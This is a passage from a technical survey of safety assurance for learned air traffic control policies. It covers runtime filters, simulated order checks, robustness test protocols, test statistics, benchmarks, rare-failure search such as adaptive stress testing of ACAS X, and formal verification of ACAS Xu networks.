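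The filter needs a safe action to choose, and in dense traffic there may be none, even when each pair of aircraft is safe on its own. Suppose B can avoid A only by turning left, and can avoid C, on its left, only by not turning left. Each pair is in its own safe set, but no order to B avoids both A and C. A reachability calculation for all three aircraft would reveal this, but it would require a trillion grid points. Without it, the filter can only choose the least bad order.

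The override also has to come in time. *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* (2019) states the guarantee for two vehicles on the condition that the vehicle applies the best avoiding action as soon as the potential conflict occurs. The F-16 filter could act immediately because it was connected to the aircraft's controls, but a filter for air traffic control can only send an order to a pilot. If the pilot takes 30 seconds to turn, the distance between two aircraft flying straight at each other shrinks by another 6.7 NM, so every distance in the first table of this section has to increase by that amount.

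A filter that acts at intervals can also miss what happens between its decisions. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) handles this by calculating the maximum change in the barrier condition before the next decision and requiring the action to allow for it. With radar updates every 12 seconds, this allowance is large because A and B can close by 2.7 NM in that time.

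Finally, the filter's guarantee holds only if the other aircraft behave as assumed. If the filter relies on B turning away, the guarantee fails when B's pilot does not turn. A filter that allows for B steering towards A has to intervene at 17.8 NM instead of 11.2 NM, and in busy airspace it will interrupt many harmless encounters. Assuming that B may fly straight on seems a sensible compromise for airliners, because pilots ignore orders far more often than they deliberately pursue another aircraft. This assumption does not cover a pilot who mishears the order and turns the wrong way.

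A guarantee is therefore most convincing when a filter uses an aircraft's own controls to enforce that aircraft's limits. When aircraft are separated by radio, the proof still helps to find mistakes in the policy, but its conditions depend on pilots and other traffic, and each one needs supporting data.

### Simulating an order before giving it

A planner can avoid calculating a safe set by testing each instruction in a simulator first. Mallard, the rules-based agent of Kent and colleagues, does this for a whole sector. Every few seconds, it simulates up to the next hour of traffic and looks for the earliest loss of separation. It then tries standard solutions in a fixed order. For aircraft that meet head-on, it first tries moving them to parallel lanes, then a descent or a climb. The outer lanes are 7 NM apart and aircraft must stay within 1 NM of their lane, so two aircraft in the outer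 lanes remain at least 5 NM apart even if each strays 1 NM towards the other.

After each attempt, Mallard simulates the whole sector again, because a solution for A and B may create a conflict with C. If it does, Mallard tries to solve that conflict too. If three changes in a row have not produced a safe plan, it goes back and tries something else. If nothing works, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a human controller, which Kent and colleagues count as a failure.

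Mallard also ties many instructions to events instead of times. For example, an aircraft might return to its route after passing the other one, so the plan remains valid if wind delays them both. Each instruction also has a completion condition, which lets the program detect if the pilot is late or has not acted as planned.

Simulating a loss of radio contact is a stricter test than checking that a state is in the safe set. Aircraft must stay apart for 15 minutes with no further orders, so Mallard cannot leave a small margin and correct it with a second order. This reduces efficiency somewhat, although the lanes limit the loss by keeping sideways errors small.

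Simulated outcomes are samples, so they can miss the worst case. If an order keeps the aircraft apart in 100 randomly drawn futures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Mallard's tests also assume that aircraft follow their instructions, though sometimes late, and that the digital twin is accurate.

The proposals in this approach could come from a trained policy instead of written rules. The policy could suggest an order, and the simulator could reject it if the aircraft came too close in any simulated future. This check looks many minutes ahead, unlike the one-second barrier in Zongo and Wei's study. But if the policy trained in the same simulator, the policy and the check will share the simulator's errors, so the check should use a simulator fitted separately to recorded flights.

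## Measuring robustness

Filters and simulated checks protect one flight at a time. Before relying on a policy, its designers also need to know how it performs over many encounters and how quickly its performance drops as winds and pilots differ more from those in training.

Robustness is how well safety and efficiency hold up as disturbances grow or differ from those in training. The natural way to show it is to plot a measure of safety, such as the chance of losing separation, against the size of the disturbance. A second curve shows a measure of efficiency, such as the average detour. Every point on both curves comes from the same trained policy.

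Testing at only one point on the curve can be misleading. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026), the study of drones with false positions, includes a version trained without the term that encourages similar actions for true and false observations. This version behaved normally when all observations were true but became much less safe when most were false, so a test with only true observations would have missed the difference.

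Each curve also covers only one kind of disturbance. Suppose one policy turns B once and leaves a margin of 3.09 NM. Another plans half that margin, 1.545 NM, and restores the full margin with a second order two minutes before the closest approach. With errors of 1 NM, both lose separation about once in 1,000 encounters. With errors of 2 NM, both do so in about 6%, as long as the second order can still restore the margin. The two policies therefore have the same curve for error size, but only the one that relies on a second order gets worse if the radio fails.

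Generalisation, or performance in unfamiliar traffic, is a separate property. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a study of air taxis, randomly varies the number of aircraft on each route, up to 15, and counts losses of separation. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* reports a success rate of 94.1% in its densest traffic, with about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best method. Such tests can show that a policy has not just memorised its training scenarios, but they do not show how it performs when aircraft deviate from instructions unless the simulation includes such deviations.

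### Retraining or testing one fixed policy

Researchers use "robustness" for two different experiments. They may train a new policy at each noise level and test it at that level, or train one policy and test it at every level. The table shows how far the results can differ for A and B when errors are normally distributed and the penalties are 1,000 points for a loss of separation and 1 point per nautical mile (NM) of margin. The fixed policy was trained with errors of 1 NM, so it always leaves a margin of 3.5 NM.

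| Standard deviation of the error | Margin after retraining | Losses after retraining | Losses with the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 NM | 1.8 NM | 1 in 7,800 | below 1 in a billion |
| 1 NM | 3.5 NM | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 2 NM | 6.5 NM | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 24 |
| 3 NM | 9.4 NM | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 8 |

Retraining the agent for each environment keeps losses rare because each new policy leaves a larger safety margin. The results show how hard each environment is to learn and how much performance the agent gives up for safety there. Only testing a fixed policy shows what happens if the designers underestimated the errors, which is the situation that matters in operation.

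In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of times a simulated robot falls while it learns by letting a separate recovery controller take over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. They added normally distributed noise to every action of a two-legged running robot and retrained at each noise level, producing ten policies per level from different random seeds. The table gives averages and standard deviations across the ten.

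| Action noise | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

These falls happened during training, so they measure how dangerous it is to learn at each noise level, not how often a finished policy falls. Even the increase from 164 to 388 falls is uncertain, because the difference of 224 has a standard error of about 124, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 11. The drop in reward between the same two noise levels is almost certainly real, at nearly four standard errors.

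Daneshmand and colleagues also tested trained policies with the recovery controller switched off. On a four-legged robot, their policies fell 90 times on average, compared with 939 for ordinary PPO. This tests fixed policies under a condition missing from their training, though without the action noise. The equivalent for aircraft would be to switch off the runtime filter.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that added noise to a running robot's observations or actions, either in both training and testing or in testing only. Performance fell as the noise grew, and it fell fastest when the noise appeared only in testing. Testing a policy with the noise it was trained on can therefore make it look more robust than it would be in unfamiliar conditions.

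### A test protocol

A test of one finished policy has seven steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that it cannot learn during the test.
2. Run the nominal case, with no disturbances.
3. Increase one disturbance at a time, well past its training range.
4. Add kinds of disturbance that training left out. A policy trained on independent position errors, for example, should face a persistent wind, late pilots and ignored instructions.
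5. Combine disturbances.
6. Use the same scenarios for every policy.
7. Compare the policy with a geometric method and with doing nothing.

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) shows why robustness tests need several kinds of disturbance. The researchers flew simulated multi-rotor drones through the same 40 scenarios under different conditions. No flight ended for safety reasons in wind of up to 3 metres per second, although drones began to miss their deadlines at lower wind speeds. A delay of 60 milliseconds was much worse for an ordinary learned policy, which met its deadline in 81.5% of runs but stayed safe in only 2%. A test of efficiency alone would have made that policy look fairly good.

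When the researchers combined the delay with wind, sensor noise and changes to the drone itself, the ordinary policy was never safe and never on time. Two policies that could use only controllers certified in advance stayed safe in every run, both under the delay alone and under the full combination. A separate test at 100 milliseconds marked a failure boundary. Such a boundary is useful because performance that never gets worse may only mean that the disturbances were too small.

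Combinations matter for A and B too. If B flies 20 knots faster than expected, the ten-degree left turn gives a miss distance of 5.8 NM. If the pilot instead turns 60 seconds late, the miss distance is 6.1 NM. If both happen, it is 4.9 NM. The reductions in miss distance roughly add up, but only the combined test produces a loss of separation.

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one type of disturbance at a time in *Fuz-RL*. Their method checks the critic's predictions at randomly shifted states and gives extra weight to the bad ones. They added it to three existing safe learning algorithms. In one task, a simulated drone had to follow a path while staying between two heights. They added noise to the drone's observations, made its motors deviate from their commands for 80 steps, or changed its mass and inertia. For two of the three algorithms, the table gives the average share of constraint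 violations over ten episodes for each of ten seeds.

| Algorithm | Observations disturbed | Actions disturbed | Dynamics disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 48% | 81% | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with Fuz-RL | 28% | 64% | 38% |
| Conservative Update Policy | 4% | 37% | 12% |
| Conservative Update Policy with Fuz-RL | 4% | 33% | 12% |

The Conservative Update Policy looked nearly safe under observation noise, but not under disturbed actions. Disturbed actions are not always the hardest case, however. When PPO-Lagrangian had to balance a pole on a cart, the violation rate was 40% under observation noise and 27% under each of the other disturbances. Adding Fuz-RL lowered the violation rate or left it unchanged in 34 of 36 comparisons across four tasks, three algorithms and three disturbances.

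Wan and colleagues argue that several disturbances together often do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. They also applied all three disturbances at once, in both training and testing. That experiment shows how well a policy can learn to handle a combination, but not how well a policy trained without the combination would handle it.

### The same scenarios for every policy

Most evaluations run each algorithm on its own random seeds, according to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025). A seed fixes the random numbers that a simulator uses, including the starting positions. If two policies face the same seeds, a hard encounter is hard for both, and part of the luck cancels out:

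variance of X − Y = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

Suppose one policy plans a margin of 2 nautical miles (NM), another plans 2.5 NM, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 NM. If both policies are tested on the same 100 encounters with the same errors, their average miss distances differ by exactly 0.5 NM. If each is tested on a separate set of 100, the difference has a standard error of 0.14 NM. Pairing the encounters helps less when comparing losses of separation, where it cuts the standard error of the difference by only about a quarter.

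Pairing can fail without anyone noticing. If one policy gives an extra order, the simulator may draw an extra random number, and every later wind and delay will differ between the two runs. Drawing the wind and each pilot's delays before the encounter starts avoids this.

The comparison should include a geometric method, such as the repulsion rule Modified Voltage Potential. A learned policy that does no better than such a rule is hard to justify, because the rule is easier to inspect. A baseline that takes no action shows how many encounters were dangerous without intervention. It also shows which losses of separation the policy caused, in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely.

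Sharifi and colleagues use a rule-based policy and a random one as baselines. They also have two fleets of drones follow different policies in the same airspace, to test how a learned policy performs when nearby drones follow another one.

### What to measure

Total reward is a poor measure of robustness because it depends on the penalties the designer chose. In *BlueSky-Gym*, Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024) recommend other indicators, such as the number of intrusions and the deviation from the best track, so that researchers can still compare results after changing the reward function. For air traffic, six measures cover most of what matters.

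| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Losses of separation | Number per flight hour |
| Miss distance | The whole distribution, especially its lowest part |
| Severity | The missing share of the required distance |
| Needless manoeuvres | Orders to aircraft that would have kept a sufficient margin anyway |
| Detour | Extra distance or time per flight |
| New conflicts | Conflicts that do not occur when nobody intervenes |

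Studies are easier to compare by losses of separation per flight hour than per episode, because an episode with 30 aircraft contains far more opportunities for a loss than one with two. Carvell and colleagues had one loss in 100 half-hour episodes with two aircraft each, which is one per 100 flight hours.

The distribution of miss distances gives earlier warning than the number of losses. With a planned miss distance of 8.1 NM and errors of 1 NM, 1,000 encounters produce about one loss, but the closest tenth pass within 6.8 NM. If the errors double, that figure falls to 5.5 NM, and a few hundred encounters are enough to detect the drop easily. This works for wind and navigation errors, but a few ignored orders would hardly change the figure.

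Measuring severity distinguishes a pass at 4.9 NM, which is 2% short of the 5 NM minimum, from one at 2 NM, which is 60% short. When altitude is included, the smaller of the horizontal and vertical shortfalls should count. Aircraft that are 1 NM apart horizontally and 900 feet apart vertically are only 10% short of the required separation.

A policy that turns every aircraft far away from every other scores well on the safety measures but badly on the last three measures. An order can still be needed when the aircraft would probably have missed each other by 5.1 NM, because a small error could have removed the last 0.1 NM. New conflicts appear only in tests with enough traffic. For example, B's 18-degree turn looks very safe in a test without aircraft C flying alongside.

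### How many encounters are enough

If each encounter fails with probability p, the chance that N independent encounters all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/N

If an agent has no failures in N independent test encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 encounters without a failure, the true rate could still be 3%. The limit is 4.7/N with one failure and 6.3/N with two.

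Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion flight hours takes three billion hours without a failure, which would take centuries to simulate on one copy of a realistic simulator. A deliberate search can find failures in far fewer runs than waiting for them to occur by chance.

Small differences between policies are also hard to establish. In Zongo and Wei's comparison with accurate navigation, one policy had two failures in 100 episodes and another had eight. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.2% to 7% and 3.5% to 15%, overlap. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in nine. The second policy's true failure rate could be anywhere from a fifth lower than the first's to 39 times higher.

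Carvell and colleagues recorded one failure against nine when they compared their five-action policy with the 37-action one. The total is again ten, but this split is better evidence of a difference. If the policies had equal failure rates, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 47. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between failure rates of 2% and 8%, a tester needs about 200 episodes per policy. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800.

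All these figures assume independent trials. Eight near mid-air collisions in one bad episode are closer to one observation than to eight, so the episode is the right unit of analysis, however many aircraft it contains.

Extra test flights also cannot replace extra training runs. Approving one frozen policy requires testing it in many scenarios, but even a million flights with that policy would not show whether the same training method would produce an equally safe one next time. Comparing training methods requires many seeds because safety can vary widely between them. In Daneshmand and colleagues' results without action noise, the standard deviation of falls across ten seeds was larger than the average.

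Each point on a robustness curve is a separate comparison. If two equally good policies are compared at 20 settings, about one comparison will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level by chance. Testers should therefore choose the most important settings before they see the results.

### Current benchmarks

Standard test environments let researchers compare policies on the same tasks. Besides Robust-Gymnasium and BlueSky-Gym, they include *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a simulator for groups of drones, and Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, an open-source digital twin of en route airspace with training environments for one or several agents. Wan and colleagues used two others, Safe-Control-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium.

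| Benchmark | Tasks | Uncertainty in outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-Gymnasium | More than 60 robot and control tasks | Disturbed actions, changed robots, wind |
| Safe-Control-Gym | Pole on a cart, small drones | Disturbed actions, changed mass and size |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Robots among hazards | None built in |
| MuJoCo-Drones-Gym | Groups of drones | Steady wind, gusts, turbulence |
| BlueSky-Gym | Seven air traffic tasks | None described |
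| BluebirdATC | En route air traffic | Hidden wind and late or misheard orders in the twin that Pepper and colleagues describe |

Neither BlueSky-Gym nor Robust-Gymnasium is enough alone, because BlueSky-Gym has suitable aircraft but doesn't disturb the outcomes of actions, and Robust-Gymnasium has no air traffic. Groot and colleagues generate new traffic for every episode, so their tasks test generalisation. Each task has only one controlled aircraft, and the others follow preset rules. A researcher could add wind and delays to these tasks. BluebirdATC looks like the better starting point for en route control if the public release includes the simulated pilots and hidden wind.

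The kind of wind in a benchmark matters as much as whether it has wind at all. In the turbulence model of *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, the correlation between gusts a time t apart is e^(−tV/L), where V is the airspeed and L is a length that depends on height. For a drone at 200 feet flying at 20 metres per second, the correlation drops to 37% after about 11 seconds. A policy can therefore do well in this turbulence without being tested on a wind forecast that stays wrong for a whole flight. The simulator also has a steady wind, which does test for this and can be combined with the turbulence.

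### A test plan for A and B

Suppose designers have trained a policy with steady wind errors of up to 20 knots and pilot delays of up to 30 seconds. They freeze it and draw 20,000 ten-minute scenarios based on the encounter between A and B. The scenarios vary the tracks, speeds and starting positions, so in some the aircraft need no help. Half include a third aircraft.

The test compares the policy, Modified Voltage Potential and doing nothing on the same 20,000 scenarios at each of 12 settings. For reference, the last column gives the miss distance in the original encounter if B makes a ten-degree left turn and nobody corrects it.

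| Test | Settings | Miss distance without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No disturbance | 6.9 NM |
| B faster than expected | 10, 20, 30, 40 knots | 6.3, 5.8, 5.2, 4.7 NM |
| Late pilot | 30, 60, 120, 180 seconds | 6.5, 6.1, 5.3, 4.4 NM |
| Fast and late | 20 knots and 60 seconds | 4.9 NM |
| Ignored order | First order in every encounter | 2.0 NM |
| Radio failure | No contact after the first order | 6.9 NM |

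At 50 times real speed, the whole plan takes about 100 days on one copy of the simulator, or one day on 100 copies.

The designers might require fewer than one loss of separation per 1,000 encounters in the nominal case and at each setting within the training range. If they run 20,000 encounters at a setting, 12 or fewer losses would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the agent meets this requirement there.

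Beyond the training range, the shape of the curve shows whether the policy corrects its plans. The uncorrected turn fails once B flies about 34 knots too fast or the pilot is about two minutes and 20 seconds late. A policy that detects the drift and gives a second order should tolerate larger errors before its losses rise. If its losses start to rise at about the same point, it is probably relying on its first order alone.

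Having every pilot ignore the first order tests whether the policy detects this in 20,000 encounters, instead of the 200 that a 1% rate would give. The designers then multiply the policy's failure rate in these encounters by the real rate of ignored orders. If the policy still loses separation in 5% of these encounters and pilots ignore 1% of orders, ignored orders will cause a loss of separation about once in 2,000 encounters. The radio test detects the opposite weakness, a policy that leaves too little margin because it relies on correcting the plan later.

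If the designers change the policy after seeing the results, they need to test it on 20,000 new scenarios, because a policy they keep adjusting until it passes one set may be safe only on that set.

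## Searching for rare failures and proving their absence

Testers need about three billion encounters without a failure to show that a policy loses separation less than once in a billion encounters, and about 100 billion encounters to estimate such a rate to within 10%. Almost all of these encounters are uneventful. To avoid running so many, testers can simulate dangerous disturbances more often than they occur in reality and correct for the difference, train a second agent to cause failures, or try to prove that failures are impossible or sufficiently rare.

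### Importance sampling

Suppose B turns left by 18.4 degrees, which leaves a margin of 6 NM, and the error e is normal with a standard deviation of 1 NM. The aircraft lose separation when e is below −6, about once in a billion encounters. In importance sampling, the tester draws e from a different distribution q(e), in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

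estimated failure rate = average of F(e) × p(e) / q(e)

Here p(e) is the simulator's usual distribution, and F(e) is 1 if the aircraft lose separation and 0 otherwise.

A good choice for q is a normal distribution centred on the failure point, −6 NM, so that half of the simulated encounters fail. The weight p(e)/q(e) is then exp(6e + 18), which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for an error of −6 NM and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for −7 NM. With 1,000 encounters, the estimate has a standard error of about 8% of the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 150 billion encounters to reach the same precision.

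The example is easy because there is only one error and the tester knows where the failures are. A realistic encounter has a random draw at every step, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all the draws, so a few encounters with huge weights can dominate the average. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the sampling distribution depend on the current state and adapt it during the test. On four simulated systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary simulation and earlier importance sampling methods.

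A bad sampling distribution can hide a whole type of failure. Suppose pilots ignore one order in 100, but the tester's distribution includes an ignored order only once in a million encounters. Weighting each ignored order by 10,000 keeps the estimate correct on average over many tests. But if each test samples 1,000 encounters, 999 tests out of 1,000 contain no ignored order, and their estimated failure rate is about one in a billion. In the remaining test, the estimate is about 10, although no probability can exceed 1. The standard error does not reveal the problem in the 999 tests, because the tester calculates it from the same encounters.

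*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a similar case with three separate failure regions, where a sampling distribution with thin tails missed the third region and biased the estimate. The paper uses a distribution with fatter tails, which produces unusual disturbances more often. Another safeguard is to draw a tenth of the encounters from the usual distribution, so that no weight can exceed 10. In the example, a test of 1,000 encounters would then include one ignored order on average, and a somewhat larger test would almost certainly reveal the problem. This second safeguard catches common failures that the tester overlooked, but not one-in-a-million failures.

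### Splitting

Splitting does not require knowing where the failures are. The program saves each simulation that turns into a near miss and restarts it several times from that point with new random errors. It keeps the restarted runs that come even closer to failure and repeats the process. The failure rate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage.

With the 18.4-degree turn, the planned miss distance is 11 NM. One encounter in ten comes closer than 9.7 NM, one in ten of those comes closer than 8.7 NM, and the ninth such threshold is 5 NM, so the probability of coming closer than 5 NM is one in a billion. With 1,000 runs per stage, the test takes 9,000 runs, and the standard error is at best about 28% of the true rate. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes subset simulation, a closely related method that also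 breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones.

The method works only if failures develop gradually. When a pilot ignores an order, the miss distance drops from 11 NM to 2 NM in one step, with no near misses leading up to it. If one pilot in a million ignores the order, 9,000 runs will almost certainly include no such pilot, and the estimate will be one in a billion instead of one in a million. Restarting also adds little variety if the simulator draws the wind error once per flight, because every restarted copy then has the same wind.

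### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a second agent chooses the disturbances and looks for the likeliest sequence that makes the system fail. The system under test stays fixed, unlike in adversarial training. The second agent's reward has three parts:

- at every step, the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) of the disturbance it chose
- a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in a failure
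- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the agent favors the most likely sequence among those that end in failure. The penalty helps the agent learn from near misses.

The table compares three ways to lose separation with B's ten-degree turn. The turn has a margin of 1.9 NM and is subject to 36 independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 NM, and pilots ignore 1% of orders.

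| Sequence | Log-likelihood compared with an undisturbed encounter | How often this type of failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| One error of 1.9 NM | −180 | Practically never |
| 36 errors of 0.053 NM in the same direction | −5.0 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Ignored order | −4.6 | 1 in 100 |

The agent would settle on the ignored order. That exact sequence is only 1.5 times as likely as the steady drift, but ignored orders cause 13 times as many failures. Adaptive stress testing does not give a failure rate by itself, because the rate adds up the likelihoods of all the sequences that end in failure. A tester can estimate the rate by centring an importance sampling distribution on the failures that adaptive stress testing finds.

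Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. They received the prototypes as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so their agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and replayed them to return to an earlier moment. The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and mostly extends the promising branches but sometimes tries neglected ones.

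The simulated pilots followed every advisory exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The disturbances were the pilots' other manoeuvres, drawn from a model fitted to radar data. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

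In several two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the one told to climb was by then below the other and climbed towards it. Other failures involved very fast turns or climbs, or a pilot who manoeuvred against the advisory before complying. With three aircraft, the search exposed a weakness in how ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Each aircraft could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then received the same vertical instruction and gained no separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

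The 18% is the success rate of the search, not a failure rate of ACAS X. Each search ran 2,000 simulations from a start that was likely to lead to an NMAC. A later prototype had an NMAC in about one in 5,700 of almost six million ordinary simulated encounters. The search could not find failures caused by a pilot ignoring an advisory throughout, because the simulated pilots always complied in the end.

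Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS side by side, rewarding the agent when one system failed and the other did not. Searching from 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that occurred only with ACAS X, all from ten of those situations. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 situations. ACAS X warns later to avoid unnecessary alerts, and this left too little time in some encounters with fast climbs or descents.

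*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a related sampling method to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where ordinary simulation had found none. The researchers grouped similar failures and traced them to specific flaws in the truck's perception system. But a search that finds no failures may have missed some, so ruling them out requires a proof.

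### Proofs about the network alone

Simulation checks one input at a time. Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs by calculating bounds on the network's outputs. Suppose a tiny network has the output

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and the designer wants to prove that it is never negative for x between 0 and 2. The first term is at least 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is at least −1, which is not enough. The program then splits the region in two. For x from 0 to 1, the second term is 0, so the output is at least 0. For x from 1 to 2, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so the output is again at least 0, which completes the proof. The best current tools combine this kind of splitting, called branch and bound, with tighter bounds.

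A standard test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained them to replace a large lookup table, reducing storage by a factor of 1,000. Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is either no turn or a weak or strong turn to either side. One property to prove is that the output is always a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

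The standard ACAS Xu queries once took up to several days each, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Two researchers built one of these tools, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools.

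The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties in that test, some of which allowed changes to only a few pixels of an image. But it solved only 38 of 60 queries about image classifiers in a set that deliberately included hard cases, so size is not the only difficulty. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that other programs can check.

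A verification tool can also bound the probability of a bad output instead of proving that none can occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this for the ACAS Xu networks, given a probability distribution over the inputs. The bound still applies only to a single decision.

### Proofs that include the aircraft

A network can order a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and still order the turn back too early. Closed-loop verification therefore checks the network together with the aircraft's motion. The network gives an advisory, equations calculate the aircraft positions one second later, the network receives those positions, and the cycle repeats. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that this is often harder than verifying the network alone.

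Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with one other aircraft. They worked backwards from every NMAC, as in a reachability calculation, to see whether it could be reached from a starting point outside the system's range. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, which left a finite number of inputs, so a program could run the network on each one. They made the favourable assumptions that sensors are perfect, turns are immediate and exact, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

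Even so, the program usually found an NMAC in less than a minute, and the original, unrounded networks also caused NMACs from the same starting positions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the network turned it back. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an aircraft flying at 593 to 711 knots by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second.

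At 571 knots, just below that range, they found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in an encounter where the aircraft were also closing vertically. Random simulation would probably have missed it, because 150 million simulated encounters of this type produced only about seven NMACs, none with the aircraft flying faster than 203 knots.

An earlier study, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), obtained partial guarantees for ACAS Xu and left encounters between several equipped aircraft to future work. Closed-loop studies also still use small networks. The nine standard problems in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include controllers with two hidden layers of 25 units and with three hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20 units. Proofs for two aircraft and networks of this size fall far short of covering the 30-aircraft sectors in which Brittain and colleagues tested their policy.

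### When the aircraft's response is random

A yes-or-no proof of safety is of little use when pilots respond randomly, because some unlucky sequence of responses nearly always leads to a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Its networks give climb and descend advisories loosely modelled on those of ACAS X, and each has five hidden layers of 25 units.

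In their model, the aircraft responds each second to the advisory from the second before. After a climb advisory, it accelerates upwards at g/3 with a probability of 50% and at g/2 with 30%, and downwards at g/3 with 20%. The other aircraft accelerates upwards or downwards at g/8 or not at all, with equal probabilities. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states into cells, and use a verification tool to list every advisory that the network could give in each cell. Split cells with more than one advisory, down to a minimum size.
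2. For each random response, find all the cells that the aircraft could reach.
3. Work backwards from an NMAC, always assuming the most dangerous advisory and the most dangerous reachable cell.
4. Split the cells where these assumptions make a large difference, and repeat.

The third step uses the formula

P(c) = max over a of [ sum over i of pᵢ × (max over c′ of P(c′)) ]

where P(c) is the limit for cell c, a is an advisory possible there, pᵢ is the probability of response i, and c′ is a cell that the response could lead to. Because of the two maxima, the result can be too high but never too low.

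In a simplified version where the other aircraft descends at a fixed rate, the splitting in the fourth step lowered the limit from 100%, which rules out nothing, to 2.7%. For the full model, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of an NMAC is below 6.05% from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally, and below 4.73% if both start in level flight. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. These limits apply to the worst starting state in encounters where the aircraft are sure to meet horizontally, so the rate in ordinary traffic would be far lower.

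### What each method assumes about disturbances

| Method | Result | What the disturbance model must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, splitting | Estimated failure rate | The probability of every disturbance that matters |
| Adaptive stress testing | Examples of likely failures | Which disturbances are possible, and which are likelier |
| Proof about the network alone | Bounds on its outputs | Nothing, because the aircraft's motion is left out |
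| Yes-or-no closed-loop proof | No failure within the model | Every possible disturbance, but not its probability |
| Probabilistic closed-loop proof | Upper limit on the failure rate | The probability of every disturbance, and how long it lasts |

Katz and colleagues call their response model conservative, but it may understate how often crews fail to climb as advised. Its 20% chance of accelerating the wrong way seems pessimistic, but the model draws a new response every second, so the wrong ones soon average out. If a climb advisory lasts 15 seconds, an aircraft starting in level flight fails to reach a climb of 400 feet per minute in about 0.4% of cases. In the recordings that Londner and Moss analysed, crews failed to reach that rate in 44% of encounters, though some had good reasons.

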